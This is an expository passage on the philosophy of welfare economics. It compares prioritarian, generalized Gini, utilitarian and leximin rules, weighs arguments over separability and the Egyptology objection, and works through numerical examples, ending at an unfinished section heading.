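# Separable and rank-dependent welfare rules, and the Egyptology objection

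## What is being ranked, and the conditions a ranking can meet

A welfare rule ranks possible states of the world by how well people's lives go in them. Utilitarianism, the best-known such rule, ranks states by the total of everyone's welfare. Many philosophers and economists want a rule that gives extra weight to the worse off, but they disagree about what should determine that weight. Under prioritarian rules, a person's weight depends only on that person's own level of welfare, while under rank-dependent rules it depends on the person's place in the order from worst off to best off. With the second kind of rule, which of two options is better can depend on the welfare of people whom neither option affects, even the ancient Egyptians. Critics call this the Egyptology objection.

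The two kinds of rule can rank the same pair of options differently. *Relative Priority*, by the philosopher Buchak, describes a world of three people, Ann, Bob and Cecil. Option A puts Ann at a welfare level of 125 and Bob at 200. Option B puts Ann at 100 and Bob at 300. Cecil is at 150 either way. A prioritarian rule that adds the square roots of the levels ranks B higher, by 39.6 to 37.6. A rank-dependent rule that multiplies the lowest level by 5, the middle one by 3 and the highest by 1, then adds the results, ranks A higher, by 1,275 to 1,250.

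Now suppose that Cecil is at 0 instead of 150 under both options. The square-root rule still puts B first, by the same margin. The rank-dependent rule switches to B, 600 to 575, although nothing has changed for Ann or Bob. Under A rather than B, Ann gains 25 and Bob loses 100. When Cecil is between them, Ann is at the bottom and Bob at the top, so her gain counts for 5 × 25 = 125 and his loss for 1 × 100 = 100. When Cecil is at the bottom, Ann moves up to the middle place and her gain counts for only 3 × 25 = 75, which is less than Bob's loss.

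### Outcomes as lists of numbers

An outcome is a possible state of the world, and the rules discussed here rank outcomes using only the list of everyone's welfare levels. Option A with Cecil at 150 is the list (125, 200, 150). Person i's welfare level in outcome x, written wᵢ(x), covers their whole life. In *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) count health, length of life, enjoyment, autonomy and good relationships towards welfare. They take it to measure how good a life is from the point of view of the person living it, which may differ from what that person prefers. The formal work does not depend on this reading. D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, point out that the numbers could just as well summarise people's life expectancy or opportunities.

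The numbers already include any effect that other people's fortunes have on a person. If Ann's neighbours have so much more than she does that she is powerless, and powerlessness makes her life worse, her level is lower as a result. So both sides in this dispute can accept that inequality hurts people. They disagree about whether a person's place in the list should make any further difference once that harm is included.

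Comparisons between people must make sense for both levels (Ann is worse off than Bob) and differences (Ann gains less than Bob loses). Economists make this assumption precise by specifying which changes of scale preserve the information. If only levels and differences are comparable, we can replace every w with a + bw, where b is positive and a and b are the same for everyone, much as we can switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

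The rules need different amounts of this information. The utilitarian total needs only comparable differences, because adding a different constant a to each person's welfare would not change the ranking. The rank-dependent sum needs levels to put people in order and differences to add them up. Prioritarian rules need more. A rule that sums square roots, for example, needs a meaningful zero point, because adding the same amount to every level can reverse its ranking. It ranks (1, 4) above (0, 8), by 3.00 to 2.83, but if 16 is added to every level, it ranks (16, 24) above (17, 20), by 8.90 to 8.60. Buchak counts this against prioritarianism, since it is unclear what would fix the zero point of a life's welfare.

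A welfare rule ranks outcomes as better, worse or equally good. The ranking is usually assumed to be complete, meaning that any two outcomes can be compared, and transitive, meaning that whenever x ranks no lower than y, and y no lower than z, x also ranks no lower than z. A ranking alone is not a theory of what to do. *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2025) notes that someone can accept a ranking and still hold that moral constraints sometimes forbid bringing about the best outcome.

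### Five conditions

The Pareto condition has two parts. If everyone is equally well off in x and y, the two are equally good. If wᵢ(x) ≥ wᵢ(y) for every person i, and wᵢ(x) > wᵢ(y) for at least one, then x is better. So (4, 6, 9) and (4, 5, 10) are both better than (4, 5, 9), even though in (4, 5, 10) the gain goes to the person who was already best off. This second comparison rules out any view on which only the gaps between people matter.

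Anonymity requires two outcomes to be ranked as equally good whenever their lists of welfare levels differ only in order, as (3, 9, 1, 7) and (9, 7, 3, 1) do. A rule that meets this condition can't give Ann extra weight for being Ann, but it can give extra weight to whoever is worst off, so rank-dependent rules are impartial in this sense.

Under the Pigou-Dalton condition, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, moving an amount d of welfare from j to a worse-off person i is an improvement if wᵢ + d ≤ wⱼ − d and everyone else's level is unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a change from (10, 2, 25, 5) to (7, 5, 25, 5), where three units go from the first person to the second and the gap between them shrinks from 8 to 2. Adler (2013), in *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice*, describes such a transfer as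 non-leaky and non-rank-switching, meaning that the recipient gains exactly what the giver loses and does not end up above the giver. The condition does not cover leaky transfers such as Ann and Bob's, where Bob loses four units for every unit Ann gains, so two rules that both satisfy Pigou-Dalton can differ on whether that transfer is an improvement.

Continuity requires that small enough changes in welfare never overturn a strict ranking. If x is better than y, there is some ε > 0 such that every outcome in which each person's level is within ε of their level in x is also better than y. For instance, if (1, 9, 12, 15) is better than (1, 7, 50, 100), it must remain better if everyone in it loses a small enough amount.

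The dispute centres on separability, the condition that a ranking does not depend on the levels of unaffected people, who are those whose level is the same in every outcome being compared. Let a and b be two lists of levels for the affected people, and let c and d be two lists for the unaffected. Separability requires that (a, c) is at least as good as (b, c) exactly when (a, d) is at least as good as (b, d). For example, a rule that ranks (5, 5, 5, 5) above (10, 3, 5, 5) must also rank (5, 5, 80, 30) above (10, 3, 80, 30), because only the first two people are affected in either comparison.

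With two people, separability adds nothing to the Pareto condition. If one of them is unaffected, Pareto already ranks the alternatives by the other's well-being. Blackorby and colleagues therefore impose separability on societies of three or more. For these societies, a theorem that matters a good deal to prioritarians shows that only additive rules satisfy separability, Pareto, anonymity and continuity together.

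### Four rules

The utilitarian rule scores an outcome by the plain sum:

w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

The prioritarian rule transforms each level before adding:

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

Here g always rises, but more and more slowly (it is strictly concave), so an extra unit of welfare adds more to the score at a low level than at a high one. The square root is one example. Prioritarianism is a family of rules, one for each choice of g.

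For the generalized Gini rule, first sort the levels from lowest to highest and call them s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ sₙ. Tied people can go in either order. The score is

k₁s₁ + k₂s₂ + … + kₙsₙ, with k₁ > k₂ > … > kₙ > 0

This too is a family, which the economist Weymark (1981) introduced in *Generalized gini inequality indices*. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, calls one member standard. Its weights are the odd numbers, starting with 1 for the best off, 3 for the next and 5 for the one after that, as in the opening example. Blackorby and colleagues describe a subfamily with one parameter, δ, in which the i-th person from the top gets the weight i^δ − (i − 1)^δ. Setting δ to 1 gives everyone a weight of 1, which is utilitarianism. Setting it to 2 gives the odd numbers, and setting it to 3 gives three people the weights 1, 7 and 19. As δ grows without limit, the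 ranking comes to depend only on the worst-off person.

Leximin ranks outcomes without giving them scores. It compares the worst-off person in x with the worst-off person in y, and the outcome whose worst-off person is better off is better. If those two are equally well off, it compares the second worst off, and so on up. In the sorted notation, x is better than y if sᵣ(x) > sᵣ(y) at the first place r where the two sorted lists differ. If the lists never differ, the outcomes are equally good.

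Here are the four rules applied to Ann and Bob's case, with scores for A first:

| Rule | Cecil at 150 | Cecil at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 475 to 550, B better | 325 to 400, B better |
| Prioritarian, g = square root | 37.6 to 39.6, B better | 25.3 to 27.3, B better |
| Generalized Gini, weights 5, 3, 1 | 1,275 to 1,250, A better | 575 to 600, B better |
| Leximin | 125 beats 100, A better | tie at 0, then 125 beats 100, A better |

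Another prioritarian rule might rank A higher if its g flattened out quickly enough. But it would then rank A higher whatever Cecil's welfare level, because Cecil adds the same g(w) to both totals.

The table of conditions looks like this:

| Rule | Pareto | Anonymity | Pigou-Dalton | Continuity | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Prioritarian | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
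| Generalized Gini | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Leximin | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

Utilitarianism fails Pigou-Dalton because a transfer in which nothing is lost leaves the total unchanged. Buchak compares (200, 100, 300) with (200, 200, 200). Both sum to 600, so utilitarianism ranks them equally. On a prioritarian rule with g(100) = 100, g(200) = 190 and g(300) = 250, the equal outcome scores 570 and the unequal one 540. With rank weights of 5, 3 and 1, from worst off to best off, the equal outcome scores 1,800 and the unequal one 1,400.

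The generalized Gini rule can violate separability without anyone dropping to the bottom as Cecil did. With the four-person lists from the definition and weights of 7, 5, 3 and 1, (5, 5, 5, 5) beats (10, 3, 5, 5) by 80 to 71. If the two unaffected people are raised to 80 and 30, the second list wins by 241 to 230. In the original second list, the unaffected people rank between the two affected ones, whose weights are therefore 7 and 1. Once the unaffected people rank above both, those weights are 7 and 5, so the better-off person's gain counts for more.

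### Why leximin is separable

Leximin is separable, even though it orders people from worst off to best off, as the generalized Gini rule does. Between outcomes x and y, leximin ranks as better the one with fewer people at the lowest welfare level where the two have different numbers of people. An unaffected person adds one to the count at the same level in both outcomes. Moving that person to another level in both therefore leaves the differences between the counts unchanged, and so the ranking too.

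Under the generalized Gini rule, the rate at which gains to Ann can justify losses to Bob depends on the ratio of their two weights, and that ratio changes when somebody comes between them in the order. Under leximin, a gain to Ann justifies any loss to Bob that leaves him above her, so the rate is unlimited and stays the same when somebody comes between them. Separability is thus compatible with extreme concern for the worst off, and also with the moderate concern of prioritarians. It conflicts with attaching finite, unequal weights to places in the order.

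Tie-breaking also matters for separability. Maximin, the simpler rule based only on the worst-off person's welfare, violates separability because it ranks A above B when Cecil is at 150 but ranks them equally when Cecil is at 0.

Leximin violates continuity, so a tiny change in welfare can reverse its ranking of two outcomes. It ranks (1, 9, 12, 15) above (1, 7, 50, 100), because the worst off tie and the second worst off have 9 rather than 7. If everyone in the first outcome loses a thousandth of a unit, the order reverses, since 0.999 is less than 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more troubling example, in which a pill can either cure a whole group of a serious chronic illness or keep one person's headaches from getting slightly worse. If that person has the same illness and is a little worse off than the others, leximin favours helping with the headaches, however large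 the group, a degree of priority that few people who favour the worse off would want.

### When the number of people can change

So far we have assumed a fixed population, in which the same people exist in every outcome and only their levels vary. Many choices also affect who will exist and how many people there will be. Comparing (6, 6) with (6, 6, 3) requires a rule that can rank lists of different lengths, and none of the five conditions applies to such a pair.

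Rules that always agree for a fixed population, such as ranking by total welfare and ranking by average welfare, can disagree when the number of people changes. Adding a person at level 3 to (6, 6) raises the total from 12 to 15 but lowers the average from 6 to 5. Adding the same person to (2, 2) raises both. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, call the level at which adding a person leaves an outcome exactly as good as before the critical level. For the total rule it is 0, which by convention represents a neutral life, one as good for the person as having no experiences at all. For the average rule it is the existing average, so it depends on people whom the addition does not affect. Derek Parfit first used the example of the Egyptians to object to this feature of the average rule.

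Blackorby and colleagues use the name existence independence for the counterpart of separability when the population can change. Let u and v be lists of welfare levels that may differ in length, and let c be a background population, the people who exist at the same levels whichever option the decision-maker takes. The condition requires that (u, c) is at least as good as (v, c) exactly when u is at least as good as v. The total and average rules are both separable when the population is fixed, but only the total rule satisfies existence independence.

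Before the generalized Gini rule can compare populations of different sizes, it needs weights for each size, because a list of weights for two people contains no weight for a third. If the weights are the odd numbers at every size, (6, 6) scores 3 × 6 + 1 × 6 = 24 and (3, 6, 6) scores 5 × 3 + 3 × 6 + 1 × 6 = 39, so adding a person at level 3 makes the outcome better. Dividing the weights by their sum, as Nebel does, never affects a comparison between outcomes of the same size, but here it changes the scores to 6 and 4.33, so adding the same person makes the outcome worse.

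## Prioritarians who accept separability

Derek Parfit made prioritarianism prominent among philosophers with a lecture in 1991. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he began with Thomas Nagel's case of a parent choosing between the city, where a child with a serious health condition can get treatment, and a suburb that would suit a healthy child better. The healthy child's welfare would be 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the other child's would be 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. Total welfare is therefore higher in the suburb, at 34 rather than 30. Nagel described choosing the city as an egalitarian decision, but Parfit thought a parent could choose it without valuing equality. On his Priority View, a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it, so one unit for the child at 9 may outweigh five units for the child at 20.

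The Priority View doesn't specify how much more benefits to worse-off people matter. If g is the square root, the suburb still has the higher total, 8.00 to 7.63. If g(w) is −1/w, which flattens out faster, the city's total is slightly higher, −0.150 to −0.151.

Parfit explained the view with an analogy. People at high altitudes find it harder to breathe than people lower down, but they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Parfit (2012) makes the same point in *Another Defence of the Priority View* with two strangers, Tom, who is very badly off, and Ted, who is very well off. We have a stronger reason to benefit Tom, and it would be just as strong if Ted were no better off than Tom. Tom is worse off than Ted, but his priority depends only on his own level. The analogy clarifies the view but does not show that it is correct. A defender of rank-dependent rules can reply that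 moral priority is more like waiting in a queue, where how long someone waits depends on how many people are ahead.

Parfit also argued that the Priority View avoids an objection to valuing equality for its own sake, which is that it would then be in one way better if the better off lost what they had and nobody gained. This argument does little to support separability, because a rule that isn't separable can avoid the objection too. Broome's *Lessons from economics* describes one that multiplies people's levels together in pairs and adds the products. Lowering somebody's level never raises any of the products, so the rule doesn't count such losses as better in any way.

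### From the conditions to a sum

Between 1952 and 1968, the economists Marcus Fleming, Gérard Debreu and Terence Gorman proved versions of the theorem that only additive rules satisfy all of separability, continuity, Pareto and anonymity. Adler's statement of the theorem adds the Pigou-Dalton condition, which narrows the additive rules to the prioritarian ones. In *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?*, Alexandrie (2023) states that a rule satisfies all five conditions if and only if it is prioritarian.

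The proof derives a sum from conditions that don't mention addition by using one person's gain to measure everyone else's. Ann and Cecil start at 0, and Bob is at any level b. We first find the level a₁ for Ann that makes (a₁, b, 0) exactly as good as (0, b, 1), so that her rise is worth the same as Cecil's rise from 0 to 1. By anonymity, a₁ is 1. We then find the level a₂ that makes (a₂, b, 0) exactly as good as (1, b, 1), and so on. If the levels are 1, 4, 9 and 16, each step is worth one rise for Cecil, so we can set g(0) = 0, g(1) = 1, g(4) = 2, g(9) = 3 and g(16) = 4, and g is the square root at these levels.

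Continuity guarantees that these exact matches exist, as long as Cecil's rise is small enough. Under leximin, there are no such matches after the first step. However high Ann's welfare is, (a₂, b, 0) is worse than (1, b, 1), because Cecil is still at 0.

Bob is unaffected in every comparison, so separability keeps the steps the same whatever his level. Under the generalized Gini rule with weights of 5, 3 and 1, the steps depend on Bob's level. The level a₂ is 4 if Bob is at 0, but about 2.67 if he is at 10.

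We can measure Bob's gains against Cecil's in the same way, and by anonymity Bob's steps match Ann's. If Ann now goes down a step and Bob goes up one, the outcome stays equally good, because each step is worth one rise for Cecil. So only the total number of steps matters, and we can write that total as a sum with the same g for everyone. If we start with a smaller rise for Cecil, we get levels between the steps, and continuity extends the result to every level. The method needs three people because it measures Ann's and Bob's gains against someone else's.

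Pareto requires g to be increasing. Pigou-Dalton requires that moving d units from someone at level h to someone at a lower level l increase the sum, which happens only if g(l + d) − g(l) is greater than g(h) − g(h − d). A given gain must therefore add less to the sum at higher levels, so g is strictly concave. If g is the square root, for example, moving four units from a person at 9 to a person at 1 raises the sum from 4 to about 4.47.

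The theorem shows what follows from accepting separability, but it gives no reason to accept it. Someone who accepts the other four conditions can still reject separability and favour a rank-dependent rule.

### Whether a bystander can alter a claim

Prioritarians often defend separability by appealing to the Egyptology objection, or by pointing out that separability lets decision-makers ignore anyone they cannot affect. Adler has a different argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls claims across outcomes. When we compare two outcomes, each person has a claim in favour of the one in which they are better off, and people who are equally well off in both have no claim. If only two people have claims and their claims conflict, the outcome favoured by the stronger claim is better. The strength of a claim can depend on how much the person stands to gain and on how well off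 they are. In a Pigou-Dalton transfer, the two people stand to gain or lose the same amount, so only their levels of well-being can make one claim stronger, and the worse-off person has the stronger claim.

Adler finds it hard to see why the strength of Ann's claim should also depend on how she compares with Cecil, who is unaffected. Her own level of well-being already includes any harm that Cecil's wealth does to her, so her claim would have to vary with his level for some further reason.

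Cecil's lack of a claim does not establish separability, because a person with no stake in a dispute can still affect the claims of those who have one. For example, if a government sets the poverty line at a share of the median income, a rise in the median makes more people eligible for help. To reach separability, Adler also needs the premise that the strength of a claim depends only on the claimant's own levels in the two outcomes. For a conflict between two people, this premise restates separability, so anyone who rejects separability will reject the premise too.

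The argument works better as a challenge to anyone who thinks Cecil matters to explain why, since it rules out the most natural explanation, that he affects Ann's welfare. Buchak's explanation is that Cecil's place in the order determines how much Ann's and Bob's welfare counts towards the good of all three. She starts from the good of the group, whereas Adler starts from the claims of individuals, and the claims framework cannot show which starting point is right.

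Broome thinks a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi is by far the strongest argument for prioritarianism. It concerns prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes, each with a probability. Harsanyi assumed that expected utility theory governs both how good prospects are for each person and how good they are overall. We can therefore give each outcome a number and rank prospects by the probability-weighted average of these numbers. The remaining premise, which Broome calls the principle of personal good, has two parts. If two prospects are equally good for each person, they are equally good overall. If one is better for somebody and at least as good for everybody, it is better overall.

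We can see how separability follows by tossing a coin for Ann, Bob and Cecil, using options A (125, 200) and B (100, 300) from the opening example. In prospect P, heads brings option A with Cecil at 150, and tails brings option B with Cecil at 0. In prospect Q, heads brings option A with Cecil at 0, and tails brings option B with Cecil at 150. Each of them has the same chances in P as in Q. Ann, for instance, has an even chance of 125 or 100 in both. So P and Q are equally good for each person, and therefore equally good overall. If V is the number that we give to an outcome, it follows that

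V(A, 150) + V(B, 0) = V(A, 0) + V(B, 150)

and so

V(A, 150) − V(B, 150) = V(A, 0) − V(B, 0)

A's advantage over B is the same wherever Cecil is. With rank weights of 5, 3 and 1, by contrast, P has an expected score of 937.5 and Q has 912.5.

Critics of separability can resist this by denying that prospects are equally good whenever they are equally good for each person. Suppose one coin toss will put two people either both at 100 or both at 0, while a second toss will decide which of them is at 100 and which is at 0. Each person has an even chance of 100 in both cases, but only the first toss guarantees equality. Someone who thinks this guarantee matters has a reason to reject Harsanyi's premise. Still, the principle of personal good has wide appeal that does not come from any view about bystanders, so the theorem is a stronger challenge to the critics than the claims argument is. As Broome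 says, they have to identify a premise they deny.

### One person with two possible futures

Buchak objects that prioritarianism goes wrong when there is only one person. Suppose Ann is alone in the world. By definition, going from 100 to 200 is worth as much to her as going from 200 to 300. But if g(100) = 100, g(200) = 190 and g(300) = 250, the lower step adds 90 to the moral score and the upper step only 60. A stranger who cares only about what is good for Ann would then have more reason to help her with the lower step than with the upper, which seems odd.

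With risk, the stranger may even act against Ann's interests. If Ann maximises her expected welfare, she is indifferent between 200 for certain and a coin toss between 100 and 300, and adding a tiny bonus to the toss would make her prefer it. But the certain 200 has a moral score of 190 and the toss has a score of 175, so the stranger would refuse the toss on her behalf even with the bonus.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, use a medical case to make a similar objection. Porter (2012), in *In Defence of the Priority View*, describes the original version, in which a patient is indifferent between two treatments and a stranger may reasonably share that indifference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with numbers. Anandi is equally likely to develop a severe or a slight impairment, and doctors must treat her before they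 know which. Treatment for the severe impairment would leave her at a welfare level of 4 if she develops the severe one and 7 if she develops the slight one. Treatment for the slight impairment would leave her at 2 or 10, respectively. Treating the slight impairment gives her higher expected welfare (6 against 5.5), but treating the severe one gives a higher expected square root of welfare (2.32 against 2.29).

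Suppose that there are two people and no uncertainty. Bernard will have the severe impairment, and treatment would raise him from 2 to 4. Chimwala will have the slight one, and treatment would raise her from 7 to 10. The square-root rule favours Bernard, for the same arithmetical reason it favoured treating Anandi's severe impairment. Otsuka and Voorhoeve complain that prioritarians treat one person's possible futures as if they belonged to separate people. In *Reply to Crisp*, they explain that the cases differ because a doctor who treats the slight impairment can tell Anandi that this gave her the best expected result, but cannot say so to Bernard, whose severe impairment was certain.

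Some prioritarians, including the philosopher Andrew Williams, answer that prioritarianism applies only to conflicts between people. Adler's framework gives a reason for this restriction, because no one else's claims compete with Anandi's. Buchak replies that the restriction makes the theory less simple.

Other prioritarians accept the verdict. They imagine a child, Friedrich, who may have a bad life or a good one and would receive the same five-unit benefit in either. The benefit seems more urgent if his life is bad, even though no one else is involved. Buchak thinks such intuitions can confuse welfare with the things that produce it. A daily sandwich does far more for people who are always hungry than for people with enough to eat. To benefit someone who is well fed but poorly paid as much as the sandwich benefits a hungry person, we might have to cure a minor ailment and raise their pay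 dramatically. When the two benefits are the same size, Buchak finds it hard to believe that one matters more.

Parfit questions whether expected benefits should count for so much. Suppose that either Tom is at 10 and Ted at 80 or the reverse, with equal probability. We can raise the worse-off man to 20 or the better-off man to 91. Helping the better-off man gives each of them an expected level of 50.5, compared with 50 for helping the worse-off one. Parfit would still help the man at 10. We should help him if we knew who he was, and Parfit thinks our not knowing makes no moral difference. This is persuasive for Tom and Ted, but one of them is bound to lose if we follow the expected benefits, whereas no one is bound to lose in Anandi's case.

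Prioritarians can also apply g at a different stage. The rule that went against Anandi's interests, ex post prioritarianism, adds up g(welfare) in each possible outcome and then takes the expected value. Ex ante prioritarianism works out each person's expected welfare first and then applies g. It compares √5.5 with √6, so its ranking matches Anandi's. But it also ranks some pairs of prospects equally even though one is sure to turn out worse. Suppose a coin toss will put either Carlie at 80 and Dave at 20, or the reverse. Each has an expected level of 50, so the rule ranks the toss equally with 50 for both. By Pigou-Dalton, however, (80, 20) and (20, 80) are both worse than (50, 50).

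Alexandrie examines another rule, which ranks prospects by the expected value of an outcome's "equal level", the level that would make the outcome just as good if everyone had it. This helps with a case from the philosopher Toby Ord, in which we choose between a gamble that puts two people both at 4 or both at 100, with equal probability, and an option that puts them at 36 and 49 for certain. The gamble guarantees equality and gives each person a higher expected level, 52. With the square root as g, ex post prioritarianism still ranks the certain option higher, by 13 to 12, because the concave g makes it averse to risk as well as to inequality. The equal-level rule ranks the gamble higher, by 52 to 42.25. When there is only one person, the equal level is that person's own level, so this rule agrees with Anandi too.

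The equal-level rule violates separability under risk. Suppose Anandi has a neighbour, Cecil, whose level her treatment cannot change. If Cecil is at 25, the equal-level rule with the square root favours treating the slight impairment, by 13.47 to 13.43. If Cecil is at 100, it favours treating the severe one, by 37.99 to 37.94. Prioritarians who adopt this rule out of respect for Anandi's interests therefore make her treatment depend on the level of someone it does not affect, which separability was supposed to prevent.

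Rank-dependent rules do better when Anandi is alone, since her weight is then the same in every outcome. With more people, they can also conflict with expected welfare. Carlie and Dave's coin toss gives each of them an expected level of 50. Suppose the alternative is 49 each for certain. With weights of 3 and 1, the certain option scores 196, and the toss scores 140 whichever way it lands. The rule therefore ranks the certain option higher, although it gives both of them a lower expected level. Any continuous rule will sometimes do this if it satisfies Pigou-Dalton and always ranks a prospect higher when it is sure to turn out better. The one-person case therefore counts specifically against prioritarianism, but the wider conflict with expected welfare does not.

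### Telling g apart from the welfare scale

Buchak points out that a ranking of outcomes can never show whether we are giving priority to the worse off or just measuring welfare differently. Suppose we agree that it is better for two people both to have moderately happy lives than for one to have a poor life and the other a very happy one. If the poor, moderately happy and very happy lives are at levels 1, 5 and 9, the totals are the same, and we need a concave g to explain our ranking. But if we replace each level with its square root, the levels become 1, 2.24 and 3, and the plain total ranks the two moderately happy lives higher without giving any priority to the worse off.

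The natural reply is that we should measure welfare before we rank outcomes morally, and not adjust the scale to fit the ranking. Parfit adds that unless we distinguish the size of a benefit from how much better it makes the outcome, egalitarians could not disagree with utilitarians either. But prioritarians still need to say how to measure welfare.

One proposal is to measure welfare using gambles. If a moderately happy life for certain is as good for Ann as an even chance of a poor life or a very happy one, then the moderately happy life is halfway between the other two in welfare. Broome calls the assumption behind this method Bernoulli's hypothesis, after the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. The hypothesis is not obviously true, because risk to Ann's welfare might itself be bad for her, in which case the value of the gamble would depend on the risk as well as the lives. Broome thinks Harsanyi's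 theorem makes the hypothesis more plausible. According to the theorem, the numbers that describe how good gambles are for each person also determine how to trade off one person's welfare against another's.

Prioritarians who accept Bernoulli's hypothesis get an independent scale of welfare, but Harsanyi's premises then imply utilitarianism. Ex post prioritarians avoid this by rejecting the principle of personal good. They can keep a weaker version, on which two prospects are equally good if each person has the same chance of each welfare level in both. The coin-toss argument for separability needs only this weaker version, so they can still use it.

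Prioritarians who reject the hypothesis can keep all of Harsanyi's premises. In that case, g also describes how risk to a person's welfare affects the value of a prospect for that person. The treatment for the severe impairment would then be better for Anandi herself, so the one-person objection no longer applies. But these prioritarians must accept that inequality between people is bad to exactly the same degree as risk to one person. Broome finds this surprising, because inequality raises questions of fairness that a single person's risk does not. These prioritarians must also explain what makes one difference in welfare twice as large as another, if we can't use gambles to compare the two.

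Buchak argues that rank-dependent rules avoid the problem because we can infer both the rank weights and the spacing between welfare levels from the ranking of outcomes. This is true only if we assume that the rule does not also apply a concave function g to welfare. Buchak describes a hybrid rule that applies rank weights to g(welfare), and if we allow for that possibility, the ranking again does not determine the welfare scale.

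### Zeros and units

The square root needs a meaningful zero, as do all members of the Atkinson family, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson:

g(w) = w^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), with γ > 0

When γ is 1, g is the logarithm. A γ of ½ gives the same ranking as the square root, and a γ of 2 gives −1/w, the function under which Nagel's family should move to the city. Under these rules, a small gain to a person at half someone else's level counts 2^γ times as much as the same gain to the other person, and we cannot say what half a level is unless we know where zero lies.

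Buchak doubts that we could find a zero point for welfare, and thinks we seem to judge distributions perfectly well without one. Adler proposes assigning zero to non-existence. Anyone who compares populations of different sizes by total welfare already has to identify neutral lives, and prioritarians can use the same zero.

They can also choose a g that does not need one. The exponential form, named after the economists Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak, is

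g(w) = −e^(−βw), with β > 0

Adding a constant a to everyone's level multiplies every term by the same positive factor, e^(−βa), so it cannot change the order of two sums. With β at 0.5, (1, 4) ranks above (0, 8), and after we add 16 to every level, (17, 20) still ranks above (16, 24), whereas the square root reversed that ranking.

On the exponential form, the relative weight of a small gain to the worse-off person depends only on the welfare gap between the two people. If β is 0.1, a small gain to someone 10 units lower counts about 2.7 times as much, whether the two people are at 0 and 10 or at 1,000 and 1,010. At a gap of 100 units, it counts about 22,000 times as much, so a β that looks moderate for small gaps can come close to leximin for large ones.

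The exponential form also depends on the unit of welfare. If we divide every level by ten and leave β at 0.5, (0, 0.8) ranks above (0.1, 0.4), which reverses the original ranking. Multiplying β by ten restores it, so we can't interpret a value of β until we have chosen a unit. Unlike the generalized Gini rule, every prioritarian rule needs either a zero or a unit, since the utilitarian total is the only additive rule whose ranking stays the same under every change of both.

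## Defenders of rank-dependent weights

Economists first used rank weights to measure inequality. The Gini coefficient is the average gap between two people picked at random, divided by twice the mean. If three people are at 100, 200 and 300, the average gap is 88.9 (we may pick the same person twice) and the mean is 200, so the coefficient is 88.9 ÷ 400, or 0.222. Reducing the mean by this fraction gives 155.6. A weighted average with weights of 5, 3 and 1 gives the same figure, since (5 × 100 + 3 × 200 + 1 × 300) ÷ 9 is also 155.6. The two methods match exactly for every list of levels if the weights are consecutive odd numbers, falling to 1 for the highest level. Anyone who reduces average income by the Gini coefficient is therefore using rank weights.

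Donaldson and Weymark (1980), in *A single-parameter generalization of the Gini indices of inequality*, made the degree of concern for the worst off adjustable through the parameter δ in the weights i^δ − (i − 1)^δ. Nanak Kakwani reached the same index in the same year by extending Amartya Sen's measure of poverty, as Yitzhaki notes in *On an Extension of the Gini Inequality Index* (1983). Weymark then dropped the formula and allowed any weights that fall from the worst off to the best off.

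A 1978 theorem by Deschamps and Gevers gave economists a further reason to take such rules seriously. They assumed that only levels and differences of welfare are comparable, so the choice of zero and unit should not affect a ranking. They proved that any rule satisfying Pareto, anonymity, separability and a weak equity requirement must then be either utilitarianism or leximin. Sakamoto (2021), in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality*, calls this a kind of impossibility theorem, since utilitarianism ignores distribution and leximin ignores the total. On these assumptions, anyone who wants moderate priority for the worse off has to give up separability.

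Prioritarians can question the assumption about scales. Sakamoto imagines one ranking of incomes that applies g(u) to dollars and another that applies g(0.01u) to yen, at 100 yen to the dollar. The two rankings always agree, even if g is curved, because the function changes with the unit. If we require only that relabelling the same lives makes no difference, prioritarian rules meet that requirement, even though they need a zero or a unit.

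### Two ways to write the rule

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, writes the rule with an importance function I(p) instead of a weight for each rank. I(p) measures how much the interests of the best-off share p of the population count, from I(0) = 0 to I(1) = 1.

Suppose that I(p) = p². The best-off third of the population then has an importance of 1/9, the best-off two thirds 4/9, and the whole population 1. If three people are at 100, 200 and 300, we can split their welfare into layers. All of them have a first 100, two of them have a second 100, and one has a third. We multiply each layer by the importance of the people who have it:

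1 × 100 + 4/9 × 100 + 1/9 × 100 ≈ 156

If all three are at 200, everyone has the whole amount and the score is 200. The average level is 200 in both outcomes, so the difference of 44 comes entirely from the weights.

For n people with sorted levels s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ sₙ, the formula is

s₁ + I((n − 1)/n)(s₂ − s₁) + I((n − 2)/n)(s₃ − s₂) + … + I(1/n)(sₙ − sₙ₋₁)

We can recover the rank weights by subtraction. The worst-off person's weight is 1 − 4/9 = 5/9, the middle person's is 4/9 − 1/9 = 3/9, and the best-off person's is 1/9. These are the weights 5, 3 and 1 divided by their sum. I(j/n) is the share of the total weight held by the j best-off people. Under Donaldson and Weymark's formula, those people's weights add up to j^δ out of a total of n^δ, so I(p) = p^δ.

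The Pigou-Dalton condition requires I to be strictly convex, meaning that it rises ever faster as p grows. People lower in the order then add more importance than those above them. A straight line, I(p) = p, gives utilitarianism. Setting I(p) to 0 for every share short of the whole population gives maximin, which counts only the layer that everyone has.

### Ignoring people whose rank does not matter

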